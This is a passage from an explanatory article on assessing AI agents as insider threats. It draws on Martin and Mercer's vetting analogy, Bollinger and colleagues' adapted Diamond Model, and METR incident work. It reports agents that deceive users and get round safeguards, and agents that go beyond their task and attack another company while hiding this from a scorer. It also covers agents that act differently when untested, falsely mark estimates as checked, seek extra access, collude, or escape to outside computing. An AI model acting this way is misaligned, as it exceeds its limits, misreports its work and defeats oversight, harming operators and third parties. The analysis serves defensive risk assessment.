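They also cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which studied more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of conversations with chatbots. It found 698 credible incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system had, for example, deceived a user or got round a safeguard. The monthly count rose almost fivefold. People tend to share strange conversations more than dull ones, so these figures don't measure how often such behaviour occurs. Part of the rise could also come from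 more people using agents and posting about them.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test went outside their assigned task and attacked another company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) infers from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and that their attempts at concealment were aimed at the scorer rather than at people.

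An AI agent's written reasoning is unusual evidence, because no human attacker leaves a written account of their thinking at every step. But Martin and Mercer (2025) warn in *I'm Sorry Dave* that a model's step-by-step explanation may not show how it reached its answer, and add that people's explanations of their own behaviour have the same weakness. An analyst can at least compare an agent's reasoning with what it did next over hundreds of runs, which she can't do with a clerk who planted one false rule.

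Many cases will fall between delegated attacks and harm that nobody asked for. One expert told Bollinger and colleagues that a person may set a broad task and the agent may carry it out using methods the person never authorised. If a manager at the insurer tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims and the agent marks unread estimates as checked, the manager set the aim but the agent chose the method. The analyst should record the aim and the method separately because they may need different fixes, such as a clearer instruction for the aim and a technical block for the method.

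Some risk scores can't handle cases without an attacker. HRM's formula, for example, can give zero because it multiplies its terms. Guru and colleagues add the parts of their score instead. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an attack program that could spread by itself. The user has no bad intent, but the case still gets a score and someone looks at it.

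### Vetting an agent like an employee

Martin, a former head of the British government's protective security agency, and Mercer, of the Alan Turing Institute, propose treating a harmful agent as an insider. They define a human insider as a person who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could cause harm, and argue that the definition also covers AI if "entity" replaces "person". Martin and Mercer compare insiders by whether they act deliberately, whether an outsider directs them, how well they hide, when they turn harmful, and what they can reach. All five questions make sense for an AI agent, although "deliberately" is hard to define.

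The usual measures against human insiders carry over unevenly.

| Measure for staff | Nearest equivalent for an agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access and withdraw rights that a job no longer needs | The same | Well |
| Watch for unusual behaviour at work | Monitoring of the agent's actions | Well |
| Check the CV | The developer's model card and test results | Partly, since the developer has a product to sell |
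| Check criminal records | A register of past misbehaviour by AI systems | Not until someone keeps one |
| Look for debts and suspicious associates | Perhaps the data that trained the model | Badly |
| Test personality | Tests for a model's stable traits | Doubtfully, because instructions shape its behaviour |

Loyalty is missing from the table because an agent has no career or family to tie it to an employer. Martin and Mercer suggest that telling a model it is a happy and loyal employee might help, but they don't test the idea. Any effect could disappear when someone edits the prompt.

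Access is the most useful item to carry over from assessing staff to assessing agents, where it needs more care. Companies use agents for their ability to process large amounts of data, so they tend to give an agent more access than any one employee has. Martin and Mercer also warn that an agent might persuade a manager to extend its access by claiming it can't do its job otherwise.

Most known human insiders turned harmful after they joined. An agent can also change after deployment because of new data, an altered prompt or outside interference, so a check before deployment can go out of date. The insurer can repeat the check after every update, which is far easier than interviewing a clerk every month because software can run the same test thousands of times. But the results are less reassuring if the agent behaves differently when no one is testing it, as models did in research that Bollinger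 and colleagues cite.

A rule that a second person must approve a change also has an equivalent for AI agents. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another's work. Using different vendors matters because a copy of the same model may miss the same error. One expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed suggested that copies of one model, inside and outside a company, could even work together to extract information.

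Martin and Mercer argue by analogy and don't test any of these measures on an agent. They also say that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them, even for people. Access limits are safe to borrow because they don't depend on a theory of why insiders turn against their organisation, unlike personality tests, which were already a poor guide to human insiders.

### The Diamond Model without a human adversary

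Bollinger and colleagues start from threat intelligence instead. They adapt the Diamond Model to AI systems outside human control because it relies on what analysts can observe and still works when some of its four features are unknown. They apply the adapted model to two imagined scenarios.

| Feature | An agent escapes its developer | An agent exceeds its role inside an institution |
|---|---|---|
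| Adversary | The agent and perhaps copies of it | A system that the institution installed |
| Capability | Grows as it obtains more computing power | Wide powers of decision; plausible explanations for its choices |
| Infrastructure | Outside computing, accounts and money | The institution's own systems |
| Victim | The developer, then owners of the resources it uses | The institution itself |

The infrastructure and capability features apply best to AI agents. An escaped agent has to run somewhere, which may leave traces, although Bollinger and colleagues found that cloud providers and AI companies hold most of the useful records. The adversary feature applies poorly because an agent has no ideology or circle of associates to investigate, only a developer and a training history.

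The model is weakest for an agent inside an institution, the scenario closer to the insurer's. There is no break-in, there may be no single incident, and the victim is also the operator. An analyst can only judge whether the agent's decisions still match what the institution wants.

Since intent is hidden, Bollinger and colleagues look for signs in what an agent does. They asked three experts about timing, decisions and outputs. All three doubted that timing was reliable, partly because an agent could limit its activity to office hours. They had most confidence in outputs, especially excessive thoroughness (such as disguising an entire program where a person would disguise one function) and great skill applied to a trivial goal.

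These signs are better evidence that an agent did the work than that it acted without being asked. The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign did most of the work under human direction, and their output could look just as thorough. The lone hacktivist would also have shown more skill than his position suggested. To tell a delegated attack from an agent's own behaviour, an investigator still needs the instructions the agent received.

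Three opinions are also weak evidence for a ranking. When the paper appeared in June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed case to test the ranking against.

### Actors or faulty parts?

Some researchers already describe AI agents in the terms detectives use for suspects. METR's first Frontier Risk Report examines agents' means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside an AI company. METR (2026) also rates incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond its user's limits and what it did to avoid detection.

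One objection is that using words such as "motive" for AI agents assumes more than anyone knows. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge this and cite critics who compare such language to the claims about apes' linguistic abilities in the 1970s. They keep the term "threat actor" because it gives analysts a shared vocabulary, and say they aren't claiming that agents have intentions as people do. On the opposing view, an agent that deletes a database is a faulty component and belongs in the technical analysis with every other bug.

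When people delegate an attack to an AI agent, analysts have little reason to profile the agent separately. MITRE's entry on the 2025 campaign names the human group as the actor and the agents as its tools. Naming Claude as the attacker would obscure the role of the people who chose the targets.

Harm that nobody asked for is harder to assess, partly because blocking it once may not end it. If a bug sends letters to an old address, correcting the address fixes the problem. But if an agent is under pressure to settle claims quickly and the software enforces a check it used to skip, it may skip a different one, much as an attacker moves to a less guarded target. A list of known faults would then understate the risk. The analyst would do better to ask what the agent has been told to do and rewarded for in training, and what other ways its access gives it to achieve those things. She can answer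 both questions without deciding whether the agent has a mind, and the insurer can test her answers by blocking one route in a trial and watching whether the agent finds others.

Correcting an agent's behaviour is still a technical task. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover the agent's reasoning, any deception, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fix would remove the cause. An investigation that covered only the agent's reasoning could explain one incident but leave the same tendency in the next version of the model.

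A profile also has to describe a specific deployment rather than a model in general, because, as Bollinger and colleagues point out, the same model poses different risks in a defence ministry and a hospital supply chain. At the insurer, the agent can have its own row in the record of everyone who has contact with the system. The row would list what the agent can read and change, what its instructions reward, what it has done in tests, and which manager can switch it off.
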